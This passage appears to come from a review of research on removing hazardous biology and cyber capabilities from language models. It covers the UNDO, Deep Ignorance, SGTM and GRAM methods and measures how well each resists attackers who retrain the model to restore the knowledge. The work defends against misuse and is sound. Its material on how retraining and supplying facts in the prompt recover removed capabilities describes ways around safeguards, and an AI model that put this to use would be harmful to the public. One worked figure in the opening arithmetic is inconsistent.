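where N is a set of random weights of the kind normally used to start training. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.05 and a random value of 0.02 give 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.06 × 0.02, or about 0.021. If α and β are both 1, nothing of the old model is left.

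The student then learns from the undamaged unlearned model until it recovers 95% of that model's performance on the retain set or until it has gone through the pretraining data once. This takes longer when the student has been damaged more.

Lee and colleagues measured robustness on a scale from 0, for unlearning alone, to 1, for a model trained on filtered data. For example, if relearning brought accuracy on the target to 80% after unlearning alone, 40% after filtering and 60% after UNDO, UNDO's robustness would be 0.5. In the language experiment, robustness rose roughly in proportion to the computation spent, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. In arithmetic, α had to be at least 0.55 for a meaningful improvement. β mattered much less than α.

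At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, because the text used for distillation can stay unlabelled, whereas filtering requires classifying every document. Developers can use UNDO on a capability discovered only after pretraining, when filtering would mean retraining from scratch.

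The test on hazardous knowledge was less successful. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about 2 billion weights, using α = 0.25 and no added noise. Relearning became slower in both biology and cybersecurity, but the MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general knowledge. They suspect the repair was too short, since the student trained on only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining collection contained. A company with its own data and more computing power could train for longer, but they did not test whether this would close the gap.

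Members of the team have since acknowledged that UNDO takes a lot of computation. In one exchange, they accepted that it uses about 30% of the computation of full retraining to achieve half the robustness of filtering, and replied that no such trade-off had existed before. One of them now doubts that anyone will find a method of robust unlearning that needs little computation, arguing that removing a capability means rebuilding much of the network, and that the computation grows with the amount to rebuild. Damaging the weights makes removal possible but doesn't guarantee it, and the developer still has to test the repaired model.

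The added cost is much lower for a company that already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one, because the only extra step is to apply unlearning to the large model first. The weak point is still the quality of that unlearning, and the experiments tested the smaller models only against further training, not other ways of drawing out a capability.

### Filtering the training data

If the training data contains no documents about the target, the model can learn about it only by inferring it from other material. The largest public test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance*, in which EleutherAI worked with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford to pretrain several models with 6.9 billion weights each. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion in a final stage with more scientific and instructional text.

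The filter had two steps. The first was a simple search for documents containing at least two key terms from a list that a language model had drawn from the 24,453 papers in the WMDP biology forget set. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two and needed no further check. A small classifier then read the rest and decided which to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train a model, about a day and a half on 80 data-centre GPUs.

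One version used only the list of terms, and it removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the final stage. The other version added the classifier in the final stage, which lowered the share removed there to 4.96%.

EleutherAI also had to correct the benchmark. Always choosing the longest answer gives 46% on the WMDP biology questions, so a model can score well above chance (25%) without knowing any biology. The team therefore used 868 questions that other models couldn't answer from the options alone. On another set of 1,076 questions, the team didn't list the options together and instead compared the probability the model assigned to each answer. The filtered models scored at about chance on this second set, and their general knowledge showed no clear loss.

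For comparison with filtering, the unfiltered model was fine-tuned with circuit breakers through LoRA adapters, with and without extra training against disturbed activations. Before any tampering, filtering and circuit breakers suppressed the capability about equally well. Circuit breakers led to lower scores on multiple-choice questions, while filtering led to lower scores when the model couldn't see the options.

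EleutherAI trained the models further on the hazardous biology papers for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, in two runs with full fine-tuning and two with LoRA. The filtered models resisted this training far better than those with circuit breakers, and EleutherAI reports a more than tenfold improvement over earlier methods. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid the circuit breakers but didn't change the filtered models' scores on hazardous knowledge. This is some of the best evidence that filtering had kept the knowledge out.

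A budget of 305 million tokens is still small next to pretraining. The documents removed from the main stage totaled about 42 billion tokens if they were of average length, well over a hundred times as much, although many of them were probably harmless. EleutherAI acknowledges that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more. It expects collecting good training data to be harder, since even the harmless substitute in WMDP was expensive to produce.

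A model that hasn't learned a fact can still use it when the prompt includes it. To measure this, EleutherAI had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and tested the models with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well with the abstract, while models with circuit breakers mostly failed to use it. The two methods therefore complement each other, and combining them also gave better protection against prompts with worked examples and against disturbed activations. But no model withstood further training followed by questions with the abstract supplied.

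This weakness can be useful in a hosted model, because the provider could connect the filtered model to a database of virology papers for vetted users only, without training a second model. That restriction doesn't work with open weights, because anyone can supply the papers.

Filtering seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic and harmful text from pretraining data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to misuse than unfiltered ones. EleutherAI's hypothesis, which it did not test directly, is that answering questions about virology requires precise information that comes from relatively few documents, whereas a model can be abusive without learning any particular fact. Adding false information about biological threats to the final training stage, as a step beyond filtering, gave no convincing benefit and often raised the hazardous score.

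The experiment has other limits. The models weren't trained to follow instructions, and the unfiltered one was only good enough to score above 50% on WMDP biology. The team also left TAR out of the comparison because it takes a lot of compute and has side effects.

### Anthropic's filtering experiment

Anthropic tested filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in the same month, August 2025. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) pretrained pairs of models that differed only in whether a classifier had removed harmful documents from the training data. Both models in each pair trained on the same number of documents.

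At the model size labelled "medium", the filter lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model went from 8.7 points above chance to 5.8, a fall of 33%. Each score has a margin of 0.4 points, and if both were off by that much in opposite directions, the fall could be anywhere between about 25% and 41%. The 33% figure is easy to misread, because the model had little of the measured knowledge to begin with and kept two thirds of it. Performance on general knowledge, natural science, code and prose did not fall significantly. The mathematics results were noisier.

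A developer may learn that a filter has failed only after paying for a pretraining run. Chen and colleagues compared six classification methods on documents written by a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, but running it over a whole pretraining collection would have cost too much. They then tried a small fine-tuned classifier, both alone and with the larger model as a second check. The second check made the result worse, and the model pretrained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than it would have without any filter. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

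They did not test whether further training would bring the score back up, and left that to future work. The experiment is therefore evidence of what the model knew after pretraining, but not of tamper resistance.

### Confining the target to weights that can be deleted

A filter that catches more hazardous documents also removes more harmless ones. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the hazardous biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* finds 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), keeps all the documents and controls which weights they update.

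Before pretraining, the developer sets aside a small part of each layer for the target. In their main experiment this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each MLP block. Training then treats documents in three ways:

- On documents labelled as the target, the whole model makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights change. If the gradient is (g_reserved, g_rest), training uses (g_reserved, 0).
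- On documents labelled as harmless, training switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- On documents without a clear label, training proceeds normally.

After pretraining, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The rest of the model learns little about the target from unlabelled documents. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, they are also active on unlabelled documents about the target and receive much of the update. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training a model of 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, so the model saw 144 million such tokens. After they deleted the reserved weights, it predicted Spanish about as well as a normal model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. This share fell as models got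 larger, though the largest had only 64 million weights.

They also trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The table shows how much further training on biology each model needed to predict biology articles as well as a model trained on all the text.

| Method | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU after normal pretraining | 50 | 13 million |
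| Filter that removes biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filter that also removes medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology. To catch up, the SGTM model needed further training on about two thirds of that amount, and the RMU model on less than a tenth. By this measure, SGTM came close to removing the capability, but RMU did not.

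Training with SGTM took 5–6% more computation to reach the same loss on everything else. At the same level of general performance, the SGTM model was worse at biology than the models trained on filtered data. It also retained more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the model trained on the more strictly filtered data. The experiments measured only prediction loss, because the models were too small for WMDP to be a useful test. Shilov and colleagues expect that a model trained with SGTM, like one trained on filtered data, will still be able to use hazardous information in the prompt.

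### Modules for several capabilities

SGTM produces one model with the target and one without it. A provider with several kinds of vetted users may want more combinations, such as virology without hacking. Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) extend the idea to several targets at once. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small MLP module for each target to every layer, beside the main MLP block. The output of the layer's MLP part is

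h_out = E_1(h_in) + m_2 · E_2(h_in) + … + m_N · E_N(h_in)

where E_1 is the main block, E_2 to E_N are the modules, and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off.

On each batch of virology text, training switches on the virology module and updates it. Training updates the rest of the model on only some of these batches, half of them in the main experiment. Lowering that share isolates virology better but also makes the complete model worse at virology. On general text, training sometimes switches on a random module, so that the model's general performance doesn't depend on which modules are present. After training, the provider can leave a module out for some users, or delete it before releasing the weights.

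Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with filtering, MaxEnt unlearning and a LoRA alternative. In the LoRA version, the base model trains only on general text, and a separate adapter then learns each target. This reverses the role of the adapters described earlier, since detaching the virology adapter leaves a model that never learned virology.

They express each result as a compute ratio, which is the fraction of its full training that an ordinary model, trained on all the data, needed to predict that kind of text as well as the tested model does. A ratio of 1 means the tested model does as well as the fully trained ordinary model. The table shows results for small models trained on children's stories, where the topics to be removed included alien encounters. For the last column, they trained each model further on 128 short passages from each removed topic.

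| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The ratios for removed topics are high even with filtering because a model can learn most of what it needs for a story about aliens from other stories. GRAM's results were very close to those of filtering in every column, while further training almost completely reversed the effect of MaxEnt. LoRA scored lowest on removed topics, perhaps partly because its general performance was also lower.

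The next experiment used models with 800 million weights and four targets that were more realistic: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a rare programming language. Each target had about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion for general text. GRAM and LoRA both performed about as well as filtering did on general text, on the targets they kept and on the targets they removed. Both also resisted further training much better than MaxEnt did.

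To offer five versions of a model, a developer who relies on filtering has to pretrain five times, whereas GRAM and LoRA needed the computation of one run and added at most 10% to the active weights in the MLP blocks. With four modules, a provider can also choose any of 16 combinations. The GRAM model predicted virology text equally well with one module on and with all four on, but adding several LoRA adapters together made performance worse for every target. Roland and colleagues don't yet know why GRAM modules combine better.

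GRAM also did better when the team hid the labels of half the training data. The ratio for removed targets was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either filtering or LoRA, because filtering and LoRA treated unlabelled hazardous text as general text. However, the team hid labels at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of document, which the modules may absorb less well. Roland and colleagues list this as an open question.

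### What happens in larger models

The same team trained models with GRAM, LoRA and filtering at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, using more data for larger models. They kept virology and measured the other targets as removed. With all three methods, larger models had lower ratios for removed targets, both before and after further training, while performance on general text stayed close to the ordinary model's.

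The trend is encouraging, but the ratio compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size, and ordinary models also improve with size. In absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. A user who wants help with a cyberattack would care about the absolute level.

Further training also became a relatively weaker test as the models grew, because every model was trained on the same amount of text, about 500,000 tokens for each removed target. For the smallest model, this was more than a fifth of the text that the ordinary model had seen on the subject, and for the largest it was about 0.2%. Partly for this reason, Roland and colleagues expected recovery to shrink with model size. They say that a better-equipped attacker should recover part of the capability even from a filtered model. EleutherAI tested its filtered models with about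 600 times as many tokens.

The two largest sizes were each trained only once, and the 5-billion-weight GRAM model did unexpectedly well on virology, which the team attributes to its settings. The experiments measured prediction loss, not task performance, and stopped after pretraining, so nobody knows whether later training to follow instructions would blur the separation between the modules and the rest of the model. The developer also has to choose the targets before pretraining begins, which makes GRAM unsuitable for removing a capability discovered later. When a target overlaps heavily with knowledge the model needs, as hacking does with programming, it may be impossible to separate them with any arrangement of modules.

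### What developers have disclosed

Several large developers have adopted some form of filtering. Shilov and colleagues cite documents from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, including the model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI's pair of open-weight models. According to EleutherAI, as of August 2025 the companies had not said precisely what they filtered, how they did it, how much they removed or how they judged the result. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a model answers badly because of the filter, later training or a simple lack of ability.

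Roland and colleagues describe their work on GRAM as preliminary and say that it has not been applied to Anthropic's production models, though the company provided computing power for the larger experiments and two of its researchers took part. Chen and colleagues also presented their filtering work as an experiment.

Anthropic said it had experimented during the training of one released model, Claude Opus 4.7, with "differentially" reducing cyber capability, that is, trying to lower it more than other capabilities. Filtering, unlearning and leaving out specialised cybersecurity training could all do this, so the statement is not evidence that Anthropic used fine-tuning to remove anything.

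The choice of method affects how easily tampering could restore the capability. Unlearning after pretraining would probably leave most of the knowledge in the weights, whereas thoroughly filtering the pretraining data would keep it out. If a developer only leaves hacking practice out of training, the model may still have learned a good deal about security from pretraining, and brief further training might turn that knowledge into skill.

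Anthropic's statement is self-reported. To check it, an outside tester would need both the released model and a version without the intervention, plus permission to train them further. Only Anthropic can grant that access, because Claude's weights are closed. EleutherAI published both its filtered and unfiltered models, so other researchers can run this comparison on them, though these models are far weaker than the ones companies sell.
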